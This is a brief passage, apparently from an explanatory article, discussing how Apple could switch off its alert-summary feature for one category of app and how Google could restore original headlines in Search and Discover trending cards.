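Finally, Apple could back out easily. It could switch the feature off for one category of app and leave it running for the rest, and users would again see the alerts as the outlets had written them. Google could similarly leave ordinary titles in Search as they were. In Discover, it would have needed another heading for each trending topic card. It could have used the top article's headline, for example, but that would have meant changing a card that Google said was performing well.
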